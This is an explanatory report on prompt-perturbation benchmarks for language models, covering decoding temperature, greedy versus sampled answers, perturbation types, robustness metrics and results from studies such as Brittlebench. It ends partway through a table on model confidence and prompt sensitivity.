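# Prompt-Perturbation Benchmarks and the Use of One Greedy Answer per Prompt

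## How language models choose answers and how prompt tests score them

A prompt-perturbation benchmark rewords, reformats or corrupts the questions given to a large language model without changing the task, and reports how much the model's score changes. Such tests exist because an ordinary benchmark asks each question in one fixed wording, but people type the same request in many ways, often carelessly. Someone who misspells "capital" when asking about France still wants the answer Paris. If a model loses several points when typos are added, its published score depended partly on the benchmark's error-free wording.

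Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, but many perturbation tests collect only one answer for each wording of a question, often with the model set to choose the most likely next token at every step. The conclusions such a test can support depend on how the model chooses its answer.

### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

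$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and gives the leading token more of the probability; a high temperature evens things out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support model with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

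| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The four tokens are ranked in the same order in every column, but the chance of picking a token other than the most likely one rises from about 13% at temperature 0.5 to about 55% at 2.0.

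A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this toy model would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1.0 the model would look up the order about 64 times in 100. Many systems sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens, or from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats. One different draw early on can therefore change the rest of a long answer.

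At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats a request for temperature 0 as an instruction to decode greedily, or nearly so. Greedy decoding maximizes probability only one token at a time. Suppose a maths answer can open with method X, with probability 0.4, or with Y or Z, at 0.3 each, and suppose X always leads to a mistake while Y and Z always succeed. Greedy decoding always chooses X and gets the question wrong, while sampling from these probabilities gets it right 60% of the time.

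### The probability of a correct answer

In this report, an item is one benchmark question, regardless of the prompt around it. A prompt variant is one wording or format of that prompt. A condition is a combination of one model, one item, one prompt variant and one decoding setting. A run is one answer generated in a condition.

For a given model and decoding setting, let $p_{iv}$ be the probability that a run answers item $i$ correctly under variant $v$. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, write this quantity as P(correct) and estimate it in the obvious way, by generating many answers and counting the share that are right. Its average over all $N$ items is the expected accuracy of the variant under sampling:

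$$\bar{p}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{iv}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, models the score on a question as a fixed mean plus a random part that averages zero. Averaging over more runs shrinks the random part but doesn't change the mean.

Greedy accuracy, the share of items that greedy decoding gets right, is a different quantity because it replaces every probability with a 0 or a 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, estimated how the probability of answering individual questions correctly changes as temperature rises, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. In nearly all the curves, the probability either starts at 1 at temperature 0 and declines, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then declines. Some of the curves that start at 0 peak at a temperature just above 0. These are mostly for easy questions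 that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding but often gets right with a little randomness.

Greedy accuracy can be higher or lower than expected accuracy. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Its expected accuracy is 2/3. Greedy decoding gives the right answer when that probability exceeds 1/2, as it does for three quarters of the questions, so the model scores 75%. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging over runs and fixing the random seed do not change the mean, but lowering the temperature does.

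The gap also appears in real models. Zhang and colleagues compared greedy scores with averages over 50 samples per question at temperature 0.7. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% greedily and 29.0% on average. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, it scored 74.5% greedily and 71.1% on average. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.2% both ways on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The MuSR and IFEval figures have standard errors of one to two points, so the exact size of those gaps is uncertain. But the gaps run in both directions, so no constant correction would turn a greedy score into an expected one. Greedy accuracy is the right measure for someone who will deploy the model greedily, though Zhang and colleagues object that real use generally involves sampling.

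### Ways to change a prompt without changing the task

Paraphrase is the most familiar kind of perturbation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, give the example of rewording "What is the capital of France?" as "Which city is France's capital?" Other researchers leave the question alone and reword the instructions around it, which changes the prompt for every item in a task instead of just one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues did this for 39 tasks.

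A format change keeps the words of a prompt but alters their layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built formats such as `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>` from labels, separators and spacing. They then varied these parts, for instance by putting the label in capitals.

Typos and spacing errors damage the words themselves, as in "Waht is the captial of France?" The number of typos matters. By default, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than in most people's typing, but leaves equations unchanged. It also includes padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt, and added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 perturbations, includes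 an example that turns the question about France into a sentence beginning "I'm really eager to know".

Tests that use multiple-choice questions can also change the order of the options, for example by moving Paris from A to C. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, rearranged the options so that the correct answer was A for every item, then B for every item, and so on. This also shows whether a model tends to choose a particular letter.

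Adversarial search, by contrast, uses the model's answers to choose a wording. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as finding, within a set of allowed edits, the edit that maximises the model's total error over a dataset. One of its methods appends the phrase "and true is true" to the prompt; others replace words with near-synonyms and check whether the model makes more errors. Building one adversarial prompt takes about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Because these wordings are chosen for the errors they cause, they are not a random sample of what users type, and the resulting score is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, although Zhu and colleagues present the results as stand-ins for ordinary user errors.

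### What "semantics-preserving" requires

Each of these tests depends on the edit leaving the task unchanged, and researchers use different standards to judge whether it does. Romanou and colleagues require that the correct answer stay the same and that the prompt still contain the information needed to reach it. They had a second language model check 2,400 pairs of original and edited questions from the four riskiest kinds of edit, and it found five failures. These occurred where an edit disrupted a critical phrase, for example by splitting "greater than" in the middle.

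Tran had a judge model compare the meaning of the two texts, which is stricter than the task-centred test. Formatting changes passed every time, word-level edits 74% of the time, and the catalogue's in-scope edits 67% of the time on average. Edits designed to alter the content passed 15% of the time. A persona placed before a question can fail this comparison because it changes the message, but still pass the task-centred test because the capital of France is Paris whoever is asking. The task-centred test is the relevant one for a benchmark that counts correct answers, but it gives less guidance where a task has no single correct answer.

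Sclar and colleagues use a grammar that counts two formats as equivalent only if they have the same structure and labels, so they don't have to judge each case. Paraphrases aren't guaranteed to be equivalent. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked machine-written instructions by hand, 90% were valid for one benchmark and about 84% for another. Without filtering, one in every six to ten such instructions would be faulty, and the points lost to them would look like fragility in the model. Faghih and colleagues filter their paraphrases with judge models, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97–98% of pairs.

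### The measures, on a small example

Suppose a model answers four multiple-choice items under three prompt variants, with one run in each condition. The letters are the model's answers.

| Item (correct option) | Original | Paraphrase | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B) | B, right | B, right | B, right |
| 2 (D) | D, right | D, right | A, wrong |
| 3 (A) | C, wrong | A, right | A, right |
| 4 (C) | A, wrong | B, wrong | A, wrong |
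| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The drop is the score on the original prompt minus the score on a variant. It is 0 for the typos and −25 points, a gain, for the paraphrase. The spread is the best score minus the worst across all the variants, here 25 points. Sclar and colleagues introduced the term for prompt formats; Romanou and colleagues call a similar measure the range. Adding variants can widen a spread but never narrow it, so Sclar and colleagues describe the spreads they found with ten formats as lower bounds. For the same reason, spreads from tests with different numbers of variants are hard to compare.

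The standard deviation across variants uses all three scores instead of only the highest and lowest. It is 11.8 points when the sum of squared deviations is divided by three, or 14.4 when it is divided by two, the usual choice for a sample.

None of these figures shows which items changed. The original prompt and the typo version both score 50%, even though the typos made one answer wrong and another correct (items 2 and 3). Tran saw the same thing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Swapping in easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

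The consistency rate measures this. For each item, it is the share of answer pairs that agree, and these shares are then averaged over items. With $n$ answers per item there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the three answers here give three pairs. All three pairs agree on item 1, and one in three agrees on each of the other items, which makes 6 pairs out of 12, or 50%. The rate does not depend on correctness. Item 4 lowers it because the model switches from one wrong option to another, and a model that always gave the same wrong answers would score 100%. Nalbandyan and colleagues, who use this measure in their benchmark, think that of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its mistakes is arguably preferable.

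Changes in model ranking need a second model. Suppose it scores 75%, 50% and 75% on the same three variants. It beats the first model on the original prompt and on the typos, and loses on the paraphrase. Researchers summarise such reversals in several ways:

- Romanou and colleagues count how often a perturbation alters the order of six models at all, a loose criterion under which one swap between near-equal neighbours is enough. They also report rank correlations.
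- Sclar and colleagues ask how often a model that leads by at least some margin under one format trails by at least that margin under another.
- Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when every variant ranks the models identically and approaches 0 as the rankings lose any agreement. In the example it is 0.11.

All of these measures take the answers in the table as given. Item 2 went from right to wrong when typos were added to the prompt. The probability of a correct answer may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.10, or it may have been 0.55 under both prompts and the two sampled runs happened to differ, as they would about half the time. The table would look the same in both cases. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it produces the same recorded change whether the correct option's probability collapses or slips from just above its nearest rival's to just below it. Romanou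 and colleagues acknowledge that with a single run they cannot separate randomness in the model's output from the effect of the prompt.

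## What benchmarks with one run per prompt variant have found

Since 2023, researchers have reported that rewording or reformatting a prompt can lower a model's score by anything from a fraction of a point to most of its value. The range is wide partly because some benchmarks measure the average drop from an ordinary edit, while others measure the drop from the worst of several edits, or from one that a program found by searching for edits that cause errors.

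### Early benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues released *PromptRobust* in 2023, at first under the name PromptBench. They edited the instruction in front of each item with seven methods: two insert typos, two replace words, two append irrelevant text, and one translates equivalent instructions into English from six other languages. They measured the damage as a relative loss, the performance drop rate:

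$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the edited prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}$$

A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. Averaged over 13 datasets and six models, replacing words cost 31% or 33%, depending on the method, and typos cost 21% or 17%. Translated instructions cost 22%, and appended text 11% or 12%. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for word replacement, which doesn't match its results.)

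Ordinary slips would probably lower scores less than these edits did, and the search for damaging edits is only one reason. Zhu and colleagues started with the three best of ten prompts of each type, so they compared a favourable prompt with an unfavourable one. They also tailored the edits to particular models. One of the word-replacement methods lowered ChatGPT's score by 34%, but the most damaging prompts it produced against ChatGPT lowered the scores of two other models, Flan-T5-large and UL2, by only 5% and 8%. GPT-4's average loss of 8% is not comparable with ChatGPT's 18%, because a search against GPT-4 was too expensive and GPT-4 was instead tested on the prompts built against ChatGPT.

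Changing only a prompt's layout can greatly change a model's score. Sclar and colleagues found a spread of up to 76 points between formats, for Llama 2 13B. That is an extreme case, but larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a comparison in one arbitrary format may favour either model. Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording the instructions also changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

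*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a sentence to school maths problems instead of rewording them. One problem asks how old Jessica is, and the added sentence is about the age of someone else's father. The edit passes the task-centred test because the right answer stays the same, although the prompt contains new information. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the modified ones.

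Part of that gap comes from the choice of problems. Shi and colleagues used 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, so the original score had much more room to fall than to rise. They also report a much stricter score, the share of problems the model solved whichever sentence was added, which was 6%. But with about 40 versions of each problem, random errors on just 5% of answers would lower that score to about 13%.

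Shi and colleagues also sampled 20 answers to each problem at temperature 0.7 and took the most common one. With this majority vote, accuracy fell by 7.9 points (from 96.0% to 88.1%), compared with 22.6 points under greedy decoding. So for many of the modified problems that greedy decoding got wrong, the model still gave the right answer more often than any other. A majority vote doesn't measure expected accuracy, though, because a right answer that appears in only 8 of 20 samples wins if the wrong answers are scattered, and the problem then counts as fully solved. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used artificial problems with precisely controlled distractions and found that the distractions affect both the reasoning steps models choose and their arithmetic.

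Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested models on the open-ended requests people send to chatbots. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, corrected these by hand, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge each answer against one of its own. They took the best and worst of the eleven scores for each request, then averaged the best scores and the worst scores separately across requests. Llama 2 70B had an average win rate of 29.2%, but its worst scores averaged 9.4% and its best 54.9%.

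The 9.4% combines the lowest score on each request, chosen after the judging, so no single style of wording produces it. The figure also depends on the number of wordings. The gap between best and worst is 16 points with two wordings, 34 with five and 45 with eleven. Some gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because the lowest of eleven varying scores is always below their average.

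Cao and colleagues then tried to predict which wording would do worst, and mostly failed. A predictor trained on a model's internal states did little better than chance. When they showed Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT the best and worst wordings and asked which would lead to a better answer, Llama 2 70B was right 59% of the time and ChatGPT 51%. They also used Kendall's $W$ to measure how far different models agreed in ranking the same prompts. It was 0.44 for the three Llama models, which they call moderate agreement, and 0.24 for all seven models.

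The models agree less than those values suggest, because random rankings give $W$ an expected value of one divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.33 for three models and 0.14 for seven. The reported values correspond to an average rank correlation between two models of only about 0.16 and 0.11. Cao and colleagues conclude that bad prompts are specific to each model. That may be right, but if each score rests on one answer, chance could also have determined much of the ranking, which would make the worst prompt just as hard to predict.

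*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 250 million model predictions. It combines several kinds of prompt change, such as the wording of the instruction and the labels on the answer options, so one item can appear in thousands of variants. An average over that many variants is a far better guide to typical performance than a score on one prompt. But with only one answer per variant, a difference between two particular variants of an item is much less reliable than that average.

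### Brittlebench

Most of the models in these early tests are long out of date. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, posted *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October, partly to test the assumption that newer and larger models no longer have this problem. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six models with downloadable weights: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

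They applied 15 edits to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (maths) and LogiQA (logic). The other two, GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks), require a worked answer. On the multiple-choice questions, they let the model reason freely but told it to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, where a program would look for it.

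The table shows the losses, in percentage points, on the multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contains no worked examples. Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of edits by the loss from its most damaging edit. The means are plain averages of the losses they list for the individual edits.

| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5, worst edit (mean) | GPT-5, worst edit (mean) | Six open-weight models, worst edit |
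|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to words or spacing (6 edits) | 6.5 (3.2) | 9.3 (5.5) | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding (3 edits) | 1.9 (−0.2) | 0.8 (0.0) | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Added context (3 edits) | 1.6 (1.0) | 4.8 (4.3) | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase (3 edits) | 0.4 (0.1) | 5.7 (5.0) | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The worst-edit figures make the first group look worse than the others because it has six edits, and so more chances of a bad result, while the others have three. The figures can also mislead within a group. Claude's 1.9-point loss from padding comes from quotation marks, while padding with spaces raised its score by 1.5 points and padding with line breaks raised it by 1.0.

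Even so, the most consistent finding is that damage to words lowers accuracy. Each of the eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points to the worst edit of this kind, and a loss that recurs across all of them over thousands of questions is very unlikely to come from chance variation in single answers. Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of typos for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, a pattern that random variation between runs would not produce. The size of the measured losses is a less reliable guide to ordinary use, because the default rate of typos was unrealistically high.

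The headline loss of about 21% comes from one model and one edit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5% on the original prompts and 21.9% when they were padded with quotation marks, a fall of 21.6 points, or about half its score. Some other losses were larger. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 76.7% to 49.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20–25%. Poor reasoning alone would not put Llama's score so far below that, so many of its answers probably lacked a letter that the program could read. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered its score by up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result.

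Paraphrasing barely lowered scores, except for GPT-5. Both Llama 3.1 models scored about two to three points higher on every kind of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. These results are compatible with the large gaps that Cao and colleagues found by picking the worst wording separately for each request. Romanou and colleagues instead average one style of paraphrase over all items, so gains on some items cancel losses on others.

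GPT-5's losses are harder to explain. It lost 3.7 points when spaces were added around punctuation, while Claude lost 0.2 and no open-weight model lost more than 1.1. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 4.6 to 5.7 points, but padding barely lowered it. The losses also differed greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the interval for GPT-5's largest loss from paraphrasing ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

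#### Rankings

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models on a benchmark in 63% of cases. Most of these changes were small. With six models, one swap between adjacent models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. When the prompts had no worked examples, the average correlation between the original and edited rankings was between 0.80 and 0.91 for 13 of the 15 edits. It was lower only for padding with quotation marks (0.67) and with line breaks (0.63).

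The order is even more stable when the scores are averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Nine of the 15 edits leave it unchanged, and each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbours. Four of those six swap Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are only 1.7 points apart on the original prompts. An edit is therefore much more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one. Romanou and colleagues did not run the original prompts a second time, which would have shown how often narrow leads reverse without any edit.

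#### Answers that change from one variant to the next

Since average losses don't show which answers changed, Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in correctness occurs between variants of the same item. This share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for the two commercial ones. Because each variant was run only once, they treat the share as an upper limit on the prompt's own effect. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a share of one half means that about one item in six will be right under one of two randomly chosen variants and wrong under the other.

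The share depends on the choice of edits, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, since a harsher set would raise it. It exceeds half on MMLU and GPQA, but on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks most of the variation lies between easy and hard items. They attribute the high shares to saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in their robustness to wording. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, whose questions are hard for small models. A model that is close to guessing will also switch between right and wrong answers from one variant to the next.

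#### Code, maths and step-by-step reasoning

On HumanEval, damage to words in the prompts reduced scores to nearly zero. Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their code, for example by writing a variable name with a space in the middle, and the programs no longer ran. These losses are too large to be random variation, but they came mostly from copying, and the intended logic was often still correct.

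The GSM8K results are stranger. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both starting scores are low, given that Zhang and colleagues measured 90.2% on the same benchmark for Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model. Something in the original set-up, perhaps the prompt template or the way the program extracted answers, probably lowered both models' scores by many points before any edit. If so, the edits may have changed the scores partly by making that problem better or worse, and much less by changing the models' ability to do the maths.

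Romanou and colleagues also tested whether typos, missing function words and extra spaces reduce Claude's accuracy less under chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Without it, these edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. The 0.41-point difference between the drops is statistically significant, with about 248,000 answers in the analysis, but it is only about 15% of the original drop. One reason may be that the edits also make the reasoning worse. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated Claude's reasoning two to three points lower out of 100 on the edited prompts.

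These drops are smaller than those in the main results, where the same three edits lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. Unlike the main results, the chain-of-thought analysis excludes questions for which the program could not extract an answer, and it weights each question equally rather than each benchmark. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and neither is related to how well Claude handles typos.

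### The decoding settings behind the results

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) write in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that robustness benchmarks typically fix the decoding, for example at temperature 0, and draw one sample per prompt variant. They cite Zhu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues. The table lists the methods that these three teams and Romanou and colleagues describe.

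| Study | Temperature | Runs per condition | Items | Variants | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 71 to 1,000 in each of 13 datasets | 84 edited prompts per dataset and model | Correct label, or a text-overlap score for reading and translation |
| Shi and colleagues, main tests | 0 | 1 | 100 problems | About 40 per problem | Correct final answer |
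| Shi and colleagues, majority vote | 0.7 | 20 | 100 problems | About 40 per problem | Most common answer, if correct |
| Cao and colleagues | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text | The requests in TinyAlpacaEval, a shortened benchmark | Original and 10 paraphrases | GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the chance of winning |
| Romanou and colleagues | 0 for Claude; not stated for the others | 1 | Eight benchmarks | Original and 15 edits | Letter inside the answer tag; standard scoring for maths and code |

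The claim fits the main tests of Shi and colleagues exactly. It fails for their majority-vote tests, which use 20 samples at temperature 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues do not state the temperature or the number of runs, but their evaluation count suggests one run for each item and prompt. They count 73,248 evaluations per model for a sentiment dataset with 872 items, which equals 872 items times 84 edited prompts.

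Cao and colleagues describe one score for each of the eleven wordings, which again suggests a single answer per wording, but their main text doesn't say how the models generated it. This matters more here than in a test of short labels, because sampling can change a long answer more and the main results are the highest and lowest scores on each request.

Romanou and colleagues, whom Haase and colleagues do not cite, confirm that they used one run. They report temperature 0 only for Claude. For the open-weight models, they follow each task's settings in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, but do not list the temperatures. In the appendix, they assume that decoding was close to deterministic but acknowledge that some variation between runs may remain, particularly in the commercial models.

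The evidence therefore supports Haase and colleagues' claim about single runs better than their claim about greedy decoding. But not every benchmark uses a single run, since SCORE, by Nalbandyan and colleagues, includes repeated sampling. Of the three papers that Haase and colleagues cite, only the one by Shi and colleagues clearly supports their claim about temperature. Whether a study used sampling or greedy decoding affects how to read its results. With sampling, some answers will change between prompt variants by chance, which greedy decoding mostly rules out.

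*Brittlebench* also compares models run under different settings. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0, but they ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning and report no temperature for it. They acknowledge that the reasoning setting probably understates what GPT-5 can do. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude's by 0.4. This gap could reflect a real difference between the models, the restricted reasoning, or more variation between runs. Running each model several times on the original prompts would have helped to separate variation between runs from the other two explanations.

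## What a single answer per variant can and cannot show

A greedy answer is deterministic in principle, but it shows only which token was most probable at each step, not by what margin. A sampled answer reflects the model's probabilities, but a single sample mixes the prompt effect (the change in expected accuracy that a variant causes) with sampling noise (the variation between runs in the same condition).

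### Greedy answers and the threshold effect

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option items, each with a single token. Greedy decoding picks the right answer whenever that answer's probability is above 0.5. Suppose that adding typos to the prompts lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49 on 20 items and leaves the other 80 unchanged. Those 20 answers change from right to wrong, so greedy accuracy falls by 20 points. Expected accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, because the probability of the right answer fell by 0.02 on a fifth of the items.

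Suppose instead that the typos lower the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55 on 60 items. The right answer is still the most likely one on all of them, so greedy accuracy doesn't change, while expected accuracy falls by 24 points. Someone who sampled from this model would see far more errors with the typos, but the greedy benchmark would show perfect robustness.

The size of the drop also depends on the temperature. If the probabilities above are for temperature 1, the softmax formula gives these drops, in points:

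| Change on the affected items | Greedy | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 on 20 items | 20 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 to 0.55 on 60 items | 0 | 7.1 | 23.9 | 24.0 |

Even at temperature 0.1, the drops are very different from the greedy ones. Greedy accuracy and expected accuracy can also move in opposite directions. If the typos had the effect shown in the second row and also raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 on 10 other items, greedy accuracy would rise by 10 points while expected accuracy fell by almost 24.

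A significance test doesn't fix this. In the first scenario, 20 answers change from right to wrong and none change the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all 20 going the same way would be about two in a million. The test would correctly show that the typos changed the greedy answers, but not how far the probabilities moved.

The greedy answer is right only when the right option is more probable than every other option. With more than two options, an edit can therefore change the greedy answer without changing the right option's probability. Suppose the right option has probability 0.40 and the wrong ones have 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. If the edit changes the wrong ones to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the greedy answer becomes wrong, although a sampled answer would still be right 40% of the time.

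In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that continues "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. They use this near tie to show how rounding errors can change a greedy answer, but a harmless edit to the prompt could change it just as easily. They also argue that evaluation with a single deterministic answer consistently underestimates how fragile a model is. It does underestimate fragility in the fall from 0.95 to 0.55, but it overestimates it in the slip from 0.51 to 0.49. Their claim may be true of particular models and tasks, but it does not follow from how greedy decoding works.

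The lack of sampling noise does not make a greedy score a more precise guide to how the model would do on other questions. Miller considers true/false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. On a 100-item benchmark, the standard error due to the choice of items therefore rises from 2.9 to 5.0 points. Sampling one answer per item also gives a standard error of 5.0 points, from the choice of items and sampling noise combined, so greedy decoding does not reduce the total uncertainty here.

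Wang measured something similar when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The larger source of noise was variation between runs at temperature 0.8 and variation between items at temperature 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

### Thresholds in long answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, greedy decoding applies a threshold at every token, long before the final answer. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, whereas greedy decoding follows just one text. Suppose a maths problem has the answer 18, and a model can begin its solution in two ways, A or B:

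| Opening | Probability of next step | Probability of whole path | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.55) | 0.40 | 0.220 | 12, wrong |
| A (0.55) | 0.35 | 0.193 | 18, right |
| A (0.55) | 0.25 | 0.138 | 18, right |
| B (0.45) | 0.90 | 0.405 | 18, right |
| B (0.45) | 0.10 | 0.045 | 12, wrong |

Greedy decoding takes opening A, then the most probable step after it, and ends at 12, even though the three paths to 18 have a combined probability of 0.735. The fourth path is almost twice as likely as the greedy path, so greedy decoding also misses the most probable single path.

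Now suppose a paraphrase changes the probabilities of the openings to 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B. Greedy decoding switches to B and gets the right answer, but the probability of a correct answer has risen by less than two percentage points, from 0.735 to 0.753.

A real answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any particular path through them is very improbable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is true even of a long text produced by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the leading token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, sampling would reproduce the greedy path over 100 tokens about once in 38,000 attempts. The greedy path therefore contributes almost none of the probability behind the final answers. The greedy answer isn't necessarily wrong, because most other paths may lead to the same conclusion.

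Evidence suggests that greedy decoding often misses the answer a model gives most often when sampled. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled lines of reasoning, which scored higher than greedy decoding on every task for all four models tested. If greedy decoding always gave the most common answer, voting over enough samples would not have improved the scores.

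Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the tokens where this happens. They took one greedy answer from GPT-3.5 and tried the other likely tokens at each position. From each of these they sampled many continuations and recorded the final answers. On one question from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, through the first thirty or so tokens of the greedy answer. Then a single token made nearly all continuations end in a wrong name, Mia Sara.

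Bigelow and colleagues found many such forks across seven tasks, some of them at punctuation marks or at a choice between "that" and "who". They tested GPT-3.5, an old model, and did not estimate how often a fork makes the greedy answer wrong. But where a fork exists, a typo or a line break that barely changes the next-token probabilities can make the greedy answer continue differently.

### Model confidence and prompt sensitivity

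If greedy answers change mainly when the top options are nearly tied, a model should be most sensitive to wording on items where its probabilities favor one answer least strongly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of this kind in *ProSA*. They ran eight open-weight models on four benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. For each item, they calculated the share of template pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. They call the average of these shares across items the PromptSensiScore. The share is 0.17 for an item that a model gets right under 11 of the 12 templates, and reaches its maximum of 0.55 when the model is right under six. Unlike the consistency rate, the score does not count a switch from one wrong option to another.

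For three of the models, they also measured confidence on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark with five options per question. They defined it as the probability of the most likely next token, averaged over the 12 templates:

| Item's sensitivity score | Mistral 7B | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
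| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

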